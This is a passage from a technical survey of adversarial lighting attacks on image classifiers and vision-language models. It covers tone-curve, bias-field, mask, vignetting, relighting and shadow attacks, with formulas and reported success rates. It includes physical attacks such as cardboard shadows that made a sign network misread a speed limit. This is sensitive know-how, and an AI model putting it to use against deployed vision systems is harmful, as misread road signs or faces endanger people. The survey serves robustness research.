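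On NIGHTS, the retrained DINO was right 90.9% of the time without an attack and 72.2% under attack. Unusually for adversarial training, the retraining did not reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures.

The improvement was much smaller on LPIPS's training patches, which show ordinary distortions of real photographs. On these patches, the same model was right 74.4% of the time without an attack but only 23.7% under attack. The patches are more relevant to changes in light and blur than NIGHTS is, because the images in NIGHTS differ mostly in pose, shape and the number of objects.

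## Changing brightness, contrast and tone across the whole image

Brightening a photograph evenly has little effect on most similarity scores or most classifiers. Attackers do far better with a tone curve, which can change each lightness value by a different amount. But the stronger versions of this attack make changes that no real lighting could produce.

### An attack with one free number

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, built a "composite" attack that applies several everyday changes in sequence. Two of its components, brightness and contrast, have a single free number each. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the altered pictures are

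$$x_B=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x+\delta_B),\qquad x_C=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x\cdot\delta_C).$$

Clipping sets any value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0. The shift $\delta_B$ may lie anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2, and the factor $\delta_C$ anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3. The attacker starts at a random point in the range and takes up to ten steps, stopping early if the classifier errs:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{\text{range}}\left(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta}\right).$$

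This is PGD with one unknown instead of 150,528. The attacker needs only the sign of the gradient, which shows whether slightly lightening or darkening the picture would raise the loss ℓ, and α sets the size of each step.

The contrast change here scales pixel values around zero rather than around the image's mean, so a factor of 0.7 also darkens the picture. Other researchers would call this a brightness change. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026), for example, uses "brightness" for multiplying by a factor and "contrast" for multiplying by a factor and adding a constant. *VLM-RobustBench* also sets its brightness by a factor. Two papers that report results for "brightness" may therefore have tested different operations.

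Hsiung and colleagues attacked three versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training against L-infinity noise, one by the usual PGD method and one by a faster approximation. The table gives accuracy over all test images. The noise attack is PGD with 20 steps and a limit of 4/255.

| Training | Unaltered | Brightness attack | Contrast attack | Noise attack |
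|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 62.4% | 53.6% | 55.9% | 33.5% |
| Adversarial (fast) | 53.8% | 42.0% | 44.0% | 27.5% |

The brightness attack made the ordinary network misclassify 9.5% of the images it had classified correctly, and the contrast attack did so for 5.9%. Noise made it misclassify all of them, although the brightness attack could change each pixel value by up to 51/255, nearly thirteen times as much as the noise could.

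Adversarial training against noise made the lighting attacks more effective. They turned 14.6% and 10.8% of the PGD-trained network's correct answers into errors, and 22.8% and 19.0% for the fast version. The same pattern is clearer on CIFAR-10, where Hsiung and colleagues compared an ordinary WideResNet with three that were adversarially trained in different ways. The ordinary network had no resistance to noise and lost 5.3% of its correct answers to the brightness attack. The three trained networks kept 54.7%, 55.8% and 59.4% accuracy under noise, and lost 17.3%, 18.2% and 20.3% of their correct answers to brightness, respectively. Among these four networks, the more accurate a network was under noise, the more of its correct answers it lost to brightness, though four are too few to establish a general rule.

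The brightness attack appears to do more damage than the preset brightness changes in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. The preset changes lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 87.3% to 87.1%, while the attack lowered a comparable network's accuracy from 87.0% to 77.0%. The two tests aren't directly comparable because the brightness changes differed in strength. Still, part of the gap must arise because the attacker can choose the worst shift for each picture, since a network that classifies a photograph correctly after it is lightened may misclassify it after it is darkened.

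### Why one number does so little

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss at pixel value i. The chain rule gives the effect of a small brightness or contrast change on the unaltered picture:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta_B}=\sum_i g_i,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta_C}=\sum_i g_i\,x_i.$$

L-infinity noise of size ε raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, because the attacker can choose the direction separately at each pixel. A brightness shift changes every pixel by the same amount, so its effect depends on the plain sum $\sum_i g_i$, in which positive and negative entries cancel. In the earlier examples, the four-pixel row was 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 and the gradient was 3, −1, 1, −3. The gradient entries sum to zero, so neither lightening nor darkening raises the loss to first order. The contrast sum is −2.0, so lowering the contrast slightly would raise the loss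 somewhat, while noise of size ε would raise it by about 8ε.

The cancellation matters more in a larger image. Suppose all the gradient's entries have the same size a and random signs. Over 150,528 values they typically sum to about 388a, so a shift of 0.2 raises the loss by roughly 78a, while noise of 4/255 raises it by about 2,360a, or thirty times as much. The factor of thirty is only a rough guide, because neighbouring entries of a real gradient are correlated and a shift of 0.2 is too large for a linear estimate. It still helps explain why the attacker gains so little from a much larger budget.

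Familiarity probably matters as well, since photographs come in all sorts of exposures and a network sees many light and dark pictures in training. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions and suggests this is because such effects are common in large training sets. The composite attack's hue component supports the idea. It too has a single number, which rotates all colours around the colour wheel by up to half a turn either way, and it lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 50.9%. A large rotation can produce blue oranges or green skin, which hardly any training photograph contains.

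Clipping makes the lighting attacks a little stronger than one would expect from their formulas. Without clipping, both changes are reversible and preserve the relations between pixels. Clipping turns every value above 0.8 pure white with a shift of 0.2, and every value above 0.77 with a factor of 1.3. Clipped pixels also no longer contribute to the sums above, because pushing them further has no effect, so positive and negative entries that balanced before may no longer do so. A factor below 1 clips nothing, so the attacker gets this extra damage only by brightening the image or shifting it towards black.

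The search may also miss some errors, so the accuracies in the table are upper bounds, though probably close to the true values. It moves in fixed steps of at least 0.05 and uses only the sign of the gradient, so it tries few of the possible shifts and can get stuck on a minor peak of the loss. When Hsiung and colleagues combined five changes, gradient steps worked better than a grid search and took much less computation. But when brightness is the only change, an attacker could try all 103 whole levels from −51 to 51.

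Brightness and contrast changes do more harm when combined with other changes. Hue, saturation and rotation together left the ordinary ResNet-50 with 33.4% accuracy. Adding brightness lowered this to 25.8%, and adding contrast as well lowered it to 21.1%. A lighting change that wouldn't make the network misclassify a clear photograph can do so when the image is already near the decision boundary.

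Networks with adversarial training are especially vulnerable to lighting changes followed by noise. On the PGD-trained ImageNet network, noise alone made 46.3% of the correct answers wrong. Changing the contrast and then adding noise raised this to 58.2%, while the reverse order gave 48.8%. Noise added last can be tailored to the altered picture, and the network presumably learned to resist noise on ordinary photographs, not on dimmed or low-contrast ones. The full composite attack also searches for the most harmful order. With brightness, contrast and noise together, it reduced this network's accuracy to 16.2%, compared with 33.5% under noise alone. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the network most resistant to noise fell from 59.4% to 11.1%. A lighting attack that is weak alone can therefore undo much of a defence against noise. Including such changes in training, as Hsiung and colleagues'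 generalized adversarial training does, reduces the problem.

### From gamma to free curves

A brightness shift and a contrast factor are both straight-line tone curves. The most common bent one is gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a power:

$$G_\gamma(x)=x^\gamma.$$

A γ below 1 lightens the picture and a γ above 1 darkens it. Black and white don't change, so nothing clips, and the middle tones change most. With γ = 2, the four-pixel row becomes 0.04, 0.36, 0.16, 0.64. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) points out that two gamma corrections in a row are equivalent to one with the exponents multiplied, since $(x^\gamma)^\beta=x^{\gamma\beta}$. A correction with 1/γ would therefore undo the first one exactly if saving the picture in an ordinary file didn't round the values. With γ = 3, the 32 darkest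 of the 256 levels all round to black, and no later correction can separate them again.

A gamma attack has only one parameter, and it moves all the middle tones in the same direction. To do better, the attacker needs a curve that can lighten some tones and darken others. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes Adversarial Colour Enhancement (ACE), which builds such curves from K straight pieces and finds their slopes by gradient descent. Each parameter starts at 1/K, which leaves the picture unchanged, and the loss combines a term for fooling the classifier with a penalty on each parameter's distance from that value. ACE works on colour, and its results can look odd. In *ALA*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022) complain of purple rivers and green skies. Their method, the Adversarial Lightness Attack, keeps the piecewise curve but applies it only to lightness.

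### How the Adversarial Lightness Attack works

The attacker first converts the picture to the CIE's colour space, usually called Lab, and scales the lightness to run from 0 to 1. The curve divides that range into T equal pieces, with one parameter θ for each. For a lightness x in piece t,

$$F_\theta(x)=\frac{T}{\sum_{i=1}^{T}\theta_i}\left[\theta_t\left(x-\frac{t-1}{T}\right)+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\theta_i\right].$$

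The second term in the brackets is the curve's height at the start of the piece, and the first term adds a straight line from there. Dividing by the sum of the parameters makes the curve end at 1. If all the parameters are equal, the curve is the diagonal and the picture does not change.

In the plain version, all parameters must be positive, so the curve always rises and a pixel that was lighter than another stays lighter. Photo editors use curves of this kind. Huang and colleagues found that under this rule the attack succeeded about ten percentage points less often than other white-box attacks of its type, so they dropped the rule. For example, with T = 4 and parameters 1, 2, −1, 2, the curve climbs from 0 to 0.25 and then to 0.75, falls to 0.5, and climbs to 1. Lightness values of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 become 0.2, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.6, so the fourth pixel, which was the lightest, is now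 darker than the second.

Huang and colleagues also start the search from random parameters between −0.2 and 0.8 instead of from the diagonal. With uniform draws and T = 64, about 13 of the pieces initially slope downwards. The curve still stays fairly close to the diagonal, typically within about 0.06 at its midpoint, because the differences in slope largely average out.

These two freedoms made the images look unnatural, with overexposed areas and large patches of nearly equal lightness. Two constraints counteract this. The range constraint keeps every new lightness between the lowest and highest lightness of the original photograph, so a dim scene cannot acquire a glaring white patch. The distribution constraint penalises parameters near zero, since a flat piece of curve gives many different pixels the same lightness. Together with the attack's own objective, the loss to minimise is

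$$\max\left(Z_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i,\,-\kappa\right)-\frac{\beta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\theta_t|,$$

where Z is the network's raw score for each label, y is the correct label, κ = 0.2 and β = 0.3. The whole attack then runs as follows:

1. Draw 64 random parameters and split the picture into lightness and colour.
2. Apply the current curve to the lightness, put the original colours back and convert the result to an ordinary RGB image.
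3. Classify this image. If the label is wrong, keep the image as the latest result.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the 64 parameters and update them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 100 times.

Once a wrong label leads the correct one by 0.2, the first part of the loss is constant and only the penalty still changes the curve, so the remaining steps can make the image look more natural. The penalty's effect is somewhat indirect, because only the ratios between the parameters affect the curve. Multiplying all of them by ten would satisfy the penalty without changing the picture. In practice, the penalty pushes every positive parameter up by the same amount, which evens out the slopes, and pushes negative parameters further below zero.

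### What each freedom and constraint contributes

Huang and colleagues tested the parts of the attack on 3,000 ImageNet images, three from each category. They computed the curves on ResNet-50, then tested the resulting images on other networks as well. The success rates evidently exclude images that a network misclassified before the attack, because some rates for weak attacks are well below the networks' ordinary error rates.

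| Version | Success on ResNet-50 | Transfer to DenseNet-121 | Transfer to VGG-19 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rising curve | 84.3% | 11.6% | 24.4% | 0.072 |
| Plus both constraints | 74.0% | 6.9% | 13.5% | 0.039 |
| Plain, reversals allowed | 94.2% | 15.1% | 29.6% | 0.080 |
| Plain, random start | 85.6% | 16.8% | 30.3% | 0.097 |
| Reversals and random start | 99.0% | 44.8% | 64.0% | 0.195 |
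| Final version (everything) | 97.5% | 28.6% | 44.1% | 0.124 |

The plain curve succeeds on 84.3% of the photographs, compared with less than 10% for a brightness shift. This is partly because the limits differ, as the plain curve can change a lightness value by much more than 0.2, and partly because the curve has more parameters. The attacker has a separate gradient sum for each of 64 bands of lightness and can choose a direction for each. In the random-sign estimate, this makes a change of the same size up to eight times as effective.

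A rising curve can't take full advantage of this. If the gradient favours lightening one band by 0.1 and darkening the band just above it by 0.1, the two would have to change places, which a rising curve doesn't allow. Allowing such swaps cut the share of failures from 15.7% to 5.8% and raised LPIPS only slightly, from 0.072 to 0.080. No other change in the table reduced failures as much with so small a rise in LPIPS.

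A random start alone barely helped on ResNet-50. Combining it with reversals raised the success rate to 99.0% and nearly quadrupled transfer to DenseNet-121, but also produced the highest LPIPS. Perhaps a search starting from the original picture stops at the first small change that fools one network, while a random start leads to pictures further from familiar photographs and therefore hard for several networks.

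The two constraints then lower LPIPS from 0.195 to 0.124. They reduce the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 by only 1.5 percentage points but eliminate about a third of the successful transfers. The range constraint seems to account for nearly all of the improvement in appearance. When Huang and colleagues added each constraint separately to the plain curve, the range constraint lowered LPIPS from 0.072 to 0.041, while the distribution constraint lowered it only to 0.066.

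With access to the network, the final version succeeded on 96.2% of pictures for DenseNet-121, 99.0% for VGG-19 and 99.1% for MobileNet-v2. On Places-365, a collection of scene photographs, it succeeded on 96.4% to 98.9% across three networks. Across the twelve pairs of ImageNet networks, 19% to 45% of the images transferred. ACE transferred better in every pair, at 37% to 62%, but changed the pictures much more, with an LPIPS of about 0.29. Momentum-based noise with a limit of 4/255 transferred at 24% to 43%, with an LPIPS of about 0.05. A lightness curve is therefore a strong white-box attack, but it is no better than fairly faint noise at fooling a network the attacker hasn't seen.

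Huang and colleagues also report NIQE, a naturalness score where lower is better. Their attack got the best scores on ImageNet, around 28.6, while PGD images scored about 47.5. But their attack visibly relit the photographs and PGD changed them by at most 2/255, so NIQE is poor evidence of naturalness.

### From the image file to a lamp

Huang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the attack with real light. They photographed each of 50 objects, computed an adversarial version of the photograph, arranged the lighting so that the scene looked similar to that version, and photographed the object again from the same position. To make the adversarial version easier to imitate, they used 16 pieces instead of 64 and no random start. The new photographs fooled the classifier for 80% of the objects. In their example, a cup beside some bookshelves, the main difference was darker shadows.

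The sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. A bigger problem is that the experiment didn't include a comparison with the same objects under arbitrary new lighting. If moving the lamps at random had fooled the classifier on half of them, the computed curve would explain much less of the result. Lamps also can't reproduce a tone curve exactly, because the curve gives all pixels of equal lightness the same new value wherever they are, while a lamp affects nearby surfaces more than distant ones and casts shadows. The experiment shows that lighting changes can fool a classifier in a real room, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker can plan those changes with a curve.

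The attack's images can also be used for training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on 12,000 images, 6,000 from the attack and the rest ordinary ImageNet images. Accuracy on the lightness changes in ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted test images, rose from 58.93% to 62.01%. The researchers did not compare this with fine-tuning on images at random brightness levels, which would have taken much less computation and might have helped as much.

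### When light and dark change places

Huang and colleagues argue that people will accept reversals because they are used to real lighting, where adding or removing a lamp can change which parts of a scene are lighter. Lighting can do this to surfaces in different places. A white wall that reflects 90% of the light looks darker than a grey table that reflects 30% if the wall is in shade and gets a fifth as much light (0.18 against 0.30). Moving the lamp to the wall reverses the order.

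Neighbouring surfaces under the same light keep their order of lightness when the light gets brighter or dimmer. The letters on a page, for example, stay darker than the paper because they reflect less light. A tone curve with a falling section reverses the order of any two lightness values in that section, even if they belong to two stripes of the same shirt. Such a curve therefore does not generally correspond to a change of lighting and is closer to a partial photographic negative.

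An adversarial example can be physically impossible, as long as people would still label it correctly. The extreme case is a complete negative, in which each pixel value x becomes 1 − x. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained a small network on German traffic signs. It labelled 98.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly but only 12.7% of their negatives. Ten people who had a chart of the possible signs labelled 98.5% of ordinary pictures and 97.3% of negatives correctly. On CIFAR-10, where objects of the same class come in many colours, the best network's accuracy fell less steeply, from 84.0% to 47.9%. Hosseini and colleagues caution that a negative may not keep its label in a dataset with many closely related classes, such as ImageNet, where colouring can distinguish two species of bird.

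People find faces harder to recognize in photographic negative. In brain recordings, *Natural Contrast Statistics Facilitate Human Face Categorization* found that ordinary faces produced a distinct response from 5.1% contrast, which reached full strength at 22.6%, compared with 10.8% and 69% for negatives. *Corneal reflections and skin contrast yield better memory* cites a possible reason: the eyes are almost always darker than the forehead and cheeks, and reversing this relation impairs recognition. This is evidence against the claim that people readily accept any reversal, since they do rely on some relations between light and dark, apparently because these are so stable.

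The reversals in ALA are usually far milder than in a photographic negative. Each of the 64 pieces covers less than 2% of the lightness range, and two nearly equal greys can change places without anyone noticing. But the loss doesn't limit reversals to that size, and the distribution constraint even favours steeper falls. The strictest version in the ablation, which uses both constraints and a curve that can only rise, has no reversals and still fooled ResNet-50 on 74.0% of the photographs, with an LPIPS of 0.039. That 74.0% is a better estimate of what tone changes alone can do than 97.5%, because a photo editor could make every one of these changes with an ordinary curves tool, though the curve may be much more jagged than any photographer would choose.

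Tests on current vision-language models show a similar divide between changes that preserve the order of light and dark and changes that reverse it. *VLM-RobustBench* applied preset changes to the pictures in MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, without optimising the changes against the models. It averaged the results over nine models from four families.

| Change | Order of light and dark | Loss of accuracy (points) |
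|---|---|---|
| Stretching the contrast automatically | Kept | 0.0 |
| Multiplying by 0.1 (very dark) | Kept | 1.6 |
| Equalising the spread of tones | Kept | 3.5 |
| Solarising above level 200 | Partly reversed | 5.6 |
| Inverting (negative) | Reversed | 10.1 |

Solarising inverts only the pixels above a threshold, so at level 200 it darkens the highlights and leaves the rest unchanged. It reduced the models' accuracy over three times as much as darkening the picture to a tenth of its brightness, which leaves only about 26 of the 256 levels in use. Mild and moderate darkening by gamma correction, with exponents of 1.3 and 2, had no measurable effect. Some of the loss under inversion may not reflect a weakness in the models, because inverting the colours changes the correct answers to questions about colour. On MMMU-Pro, which tests reasoning in academic subjects and depends less on the pictures,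 inversion lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

These are averages for fixed settings. The difference between preset brightness and ALA on ResNet-50 suggests that an attacker who fits a curve to each picture would do more damage. Two recent lighting attacks on vision-language models also vary the change across the picture. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) optimises several light sources against CLIP, and *Light as Deception* (2025) relights the picture with an image generator. In both, the change depends on a pixel's position as well as its original brightness, so a bright wall and an equally bright shirt can change by different amounts.

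## Uneven lighting, in the image file and in the scene

To imitate a lamp more closely than a tone curve can, an attacker can multiply each pixel value by a factor that changes gradually with position:

$$x'_i = B_i\,x_i.$$

Multiplying every pixel by the same factor B is a contrast change about zero. If B can take any value at any pixel, the change is noise. Uneven lighting lies between these two cases, and the attack gets stronger as B is allowed to vary more freely from pixel to pixel.

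The four-pixel row from earlier shows why. Its pixels are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, and the gradient is 3, −1, 1, −3. A small increase in the factor at a pixel changes the loss in proportion to the pixel's value times its gradient, which is 0.6, −0.6, 0.4 and −2.4 along the row. If each factor must stay within a small amount c of 1, darkening the whole row raises the loss by 2.0c. A straight ramp, from 1 + c on the left to 1 − c on the right, raises it by 2.67c. Choosing a direction for each pixel separately raises it by 4.0c, but no lamp would produce the resulting pattern, which alternates between lightening and darkening from one pixel to the next.

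### A bias field on chest X-rays

In medical imaging, a bias field is a gradual change in intensity across a scan, which arises because the radiation varies from place to place. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-ray Recognition*, turned it into an attack on networks that sort chest X-rays into normal and pneumonia. They used the multiplicative model above and took logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

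$$\log x'_i=\log x_i+\log B_i.$$

Any noise attack can then search for log B. When the researchers tried this, they fooled a ResNet-50, but the field looked like noise. They therefore made log B a polynomial in the pixel's position (u, v):

$$\log B(u,v)=\sum_{t,\,l} a_{t,l}\;\tilde u^{\,t}\,\tilde v^{\,l},\qquad t+l\le 10.$$

The attacker adjusts at most 66 coefficients a and can also bend the coordinates with a 16-by-16 grid of control points. The tildes mark the bent coordinates. Penalties keep the coefficients small and the bending slight. The result is only moderately smooth, because a polynomial of degree ten can rise and fall several times across a scan.

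The three networks labelled about 88% of the unaltered scans correctly. The table gives attack success rates, with the best of five noise attacks for comparison.

| Prepared on | Bias field, same network | Bias field, other two networks | Best noise attack, other two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.7% | 7.6% and 14.1% | 1.1% and 0.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 34.5% | 7.8% and 6.0% | 2.5% and 1.3% |
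| MobileNet | 33.5% | 20.1% and 19.0% | 0.7% and 0.2% |

Four of the noise attacks succeeded on 94% to 100% of scans on the network used to prepare them. The smooth attack therefore succeeded less than half as often there, but its successes transferred far better. Tian and colleagues think that smooth changes expose weaknesses that different networks share. The size of the changes could be another reason, because the noise could change a pixel value by at most 0.1, while only penalties limited the bias field. A test with random smooth fields would have helped, since a second network might have misclassified some of these scans under any uneven exposure.

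The slowest variations seem to matter. Removing the terms with the lowest exponents cut the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 from 38.3% to 18.8%, and its transfer rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 from 14.4% to 2.2%. Part of this drop may come from having fewer coefficients. A 4 by 4 grid of control points worked about as well as a 16 by 16 grid.

### Twelve masks fixed in advance

An attacker can also do without a search. Jain, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, wrote down twelve brightness patterns, or masks, and added them to test pictures. The masks are the same for every picture and every network, so the attacker needs no access to the model. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, their fourth mask simplifies to

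$$M_4(u,v)=50\cdot\frac{u+v}{32},$$

a ramp that rises from almost nothing in one corner to 100 of the 256 brightness levels in the opposite one. The altered picture is x + kM, where the strength k runs from −2.2 to 2.2 in steps of 0.2. Negative values darken. Adding brightness is a cruder imitation of light than multiplying, because real light brightens a white wall by more than a black coat beside it.

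The table shows how much accuracy a network lost at k = −1.4, as a share of its original accuracy. The last column combines the published loss with the published gain from training on masked pictures.

| Mask | Effect at k = −1.4 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | VGG-16, CIFAR-10, after training on masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Darkens almost evenly | 8.9% | 31.4% | 3% |
| 4 | Ramp, darkest in one corner | 8.5% | 30.7% | 3% |
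| 5 | Darkens the corners | 13.9% | 53.7% | 4% |
| 6 | Darkens the middle | 72.3% | 89.9% | 47% |
| 9 | Light and dark stripes | 65.6% | 85.4% | 5% |

The second mask is nearly a plain brightness shift, since its formula varies only between about 40 and 60. The ramp has almost the same average and did no more harm, so unevenness alone doesn't help the attacker unless it suits the picture or the network. Location matters more. The fifth mask, which darkens the corners, harmed VGG-16 far less than the sixth, which darkens the middle, where the subject usually is. But the sixth mask is also very strong. It takes about 200 levels from every pixel on the picture's two centre lines, which leaves most of them black, and a person might not recognise the object either.

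Masks 9 and 10 consist of stripes about five pixels wide, and at this strength neighbouring stripes in the middle of the picture differ by about 140 levels. These patterns have hard edges and are not low-frequency, yet they produce some of the largest losses reported for "non-uniform illumination".

For the training test, Jain and colleagues altered 80% of the training pictures with ten masks, at strengths up to 1.2 in either direction. Accuracy on unaltered pictures did not fall much, and the masks lost most of their effect. The exception in the table is mask 6, which they had left out of training. A network can evidently learn to cope with a pattern it has trained on, but this result is little evidence that it could cope with a new one chosen by an attacker. The researchers name the fixed masks as a limitation of the attack.

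### Vignetting with four numbers or thousands

Vignetting is the darkening towards the corners that lenses produce in many photographs. Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AVA*, used it to compare a realistic attack with a freer version of the same attack. The realistic version multiplies the picture by

$$V=\frac{1}{\left(1+(R/f)^2\right)^2}\cdot(1-\alpha R)\cdot T,$$

where R is a pixel's distance from the centre, f is the focal length, α sets how quickly the light falls off, and T describes a tilted camera with two angles. The attacker therefore has four numbers to adjust. In the freer version, the middle factor, 1 − αR, becomes a separate number for every pixel. A penalty holds these numbers close to the lens formula inside a closed curve around the centre. Outside the curve they are free, and the curve itself can move.

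The realistic version fooled ResNet-50 on 9.4% of a set of ImageNet-style photographs, and the freer version on 96.8%. For three other networks, the realistic version fooled them on 13.1% to 20.7% of the photographs and the freer version on 98.3% to 99.2%. The freer pictures prepared on ResNet-50 also transferred better, with 20.3% to 24.0% of them fooling another network, compared with 3.3% to 4.1% of the realistic ones.

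The higher figures are weak evidence about vignetting, and the 9.4% is the better estimate of what a lens could do. The freer attack's objective doesn't make neighbouring pixels outside the curve change alike, so the darkened border can contain a noise pattern. Tian and colleagues also ran the attacked pictures through Zero-DCE, a network that corrects poor lighting. The attack had cut ResNet-50's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 66.1% to 19.7%, and the correction raised it only to 29.4%. If dark corners had caused most of the damage, a lighting correction would probably have undone more of it, although Zero-DCE was built for dim photographs and not for lens effects.

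### Relit faces

A relighting attack goes further and takes the shape of the subject into account. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, estimated the direction in which each point of a face points, N, and the light falling on it, L. They then computed the face under new light L′:

$$x'=\frac{f(N,L')}{f(N,L)}\,x.$$

Here f gives the shading of a matt surface. The fraction is again a field of factors, but it follows the shape of the nose and cheeks, as real shading would. Only nine numbers describe the light, and the attacker may change each by at most ε. The search makes the relit face as dissimilar as possible to the original, as measured by FaceNet, a face recognition network.

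The researchers measured the damage by the AUC, which is the chance that a network rates two pictures of the same person as more alike than pictures of two different people. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. These are the results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The light was always computed to attack FaceNet.

| Light | FaceNet | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.961 |
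| Random change, ε = 0.4 | 0.993 | 0.926 | 0.942 |
| Searched change, ε = 0.4 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.849 |
| Random change, ε = 0.8 | 0.951 | 0.877 | 0.884 |
| Searched change, ε = 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.733 |

Unlike the lens attack, this one works almost as well on other networks as on the one it was computed on. The search has so few numbers to adjust that it can hardly exploit the quirks of a single network, so it probably finds light that makes faces hard to recognise in general, possibly for people too. At ε = 0.8 the naturalness scores were noticeably worse, and the study did not test whether viewers could still match the faces. At ε = 0.1 the searched light barely affected FaceNet, with an AUC of 0.995.

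Zhang and colleagues also recreated the light for one volunteer, using a bulb on a robotic arm. FaceNet's similarity score fell from 0.71 to 0.59 under the real bulb and to 0.31 in the computed picture, so the bulb produced about 30% of the intended drop.

### Relit scenes and vision-language models

The Illumination Transformation Attack, from *When Lighting Deceives*, relights whole scenes. The attacker places three soft lights in the picture, each with a position p, a strength I and a radius r, and adds them up:

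$$F(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{3} I_i\,\exp\left(-\frac{\|z-p_i\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right).$$

IC-Light, an image generator trained for relighting, then repaints the photograph to match. Because gradients do not pass usefully through the generator, the attacker uses an evolutionary search, which tries 20 arrangements at a time for up to 200 rounds. One penalty keeps LPIPS low and another keeps the lights apart. *Light as Deception* uses the same generator but gets initial lighting that suits the scene from ChatGPT, then refines it with gradients.

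In the test, four versions of CLIP chose among 80 labels for each of 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The last column comes from *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which attacked the same 300 photographs with a single small triangle of coloured light.

| Accuracy of | Original | Random lights | Searched lights | Coloured triangle |
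|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 11% |

Random lights alone caused about half of the loss on the first two models and more than half on the last. Some of that loss may come from IC-Light redrawing the picture rather than from the change in lighting. Redrawing alone caused some errors in Shaar and colleagues' tests of a similar generator. Running the images through IC-Light with unchanged lighting would have separated the two effects.

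The attack was weakest on EVA-CLIP, the largest of the four, which kept 84% accuracy. It also made the pictures look much less natural, and GPT-4o's naturalness ratings fell from 3.65 out of 4 for the originals to between 2.11 and 2.17 for the attacked versions. The same pictures lowered the performance of models that answer questions. LLaVA-1.6 went from 64% correct answers to 43%, and random lights accounted for 14 of those 21 points. All of these tests altered the image file, so they don't show that real lamps would have the same effect.

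The triangle did more damage while covering at most about 5% of a square picture. It is half transparent, with hard edges and a freely chosen colour, and can lie across the object. Zhao and colleagues allowed their search more attempts, up to 10,000 per picture, so the comparison isn't exact. Even so, the gap on EVA-CLIP is wide, and the more damaging pattern is again the one that looks less like ordinary room light.

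### Shadows on road signs

Some attackers change the scene before the camera records it. Huang and colleagues rearranged lamps around household objects, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, cast shadows on road signs. Zhong and Liu's team first searched for a harmful shadow in the image file, where they multiplied the lightness inside a triangle by 0.43, the average they had measured in photographs of real shadows. The search used only the network's scores. Like the coloured triangle, such a shadow has a sharp edge and so contains high frequencies, even though the change inside it is uniform.

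The attack targeted two small networks, one for 16 kinds of US road sign and one for 43 kinds of German sign. It succeeded on 98.2% and 90.5% of the test pictures, with averages of 91 and 127 queries. Fainter shadows worked less well, with success rates of 72.7% and 66.7% at a factor of 0.70. Using nine-sided polygons instead of triangles raised success on the German signs from 90.8% to 97.6%, but Zhong and colleagues kept the triangle because more complicated shadows look unnatural and are harder to cast.

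Outdoors, they shaded a 25 mph sign with cardboard and filmed it while moving closer. The network misread the sign in all 220 frames, and in 96% of them it read the sign as 35 mph. Indoors, in a dark stairwell lit with a torch, the network misread four signs in 95% to 100% of frames. The tests covered only four different signs, and the study does not compare these error rates with those for arbitrary shadows on the same signs.

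The shadow attack needs one strong light source, because the shadow becomes too faint under weak or multiple lights. The shadow also moves with the sun, and in a simulation the effect lasted between dozens of seconds and several minutes. The attacker cannot directly choose which wrong label the model gives. Larger models seem much less vulnerable. *When Lighting Deceives* reports that the attack reduced the accuracy of the four CLIP models by only 3 to 16 percentage points on its COCO photographs.

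Training the small networks on signs with randomly placed shadows reduced the attack's success rate from about 98% to 59% on the US signs and from about 90% to 74% on the German ones, with almost no loss of accuracy on unshaded signs.

### Pulsed light and HDR cameras

Light can also vary over time. Many cameras produce a high dynamic range (HDR) picture by quickly taking several exposures and merging them. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones in shadows. This method relies on the light staying the same throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) disrupted this process by aiming a pulsed lamp at the camera. The pulses add more light to some exposures than to others, so the merged picture can be too dark, too bright or low in contrast, depending on the camera's software.

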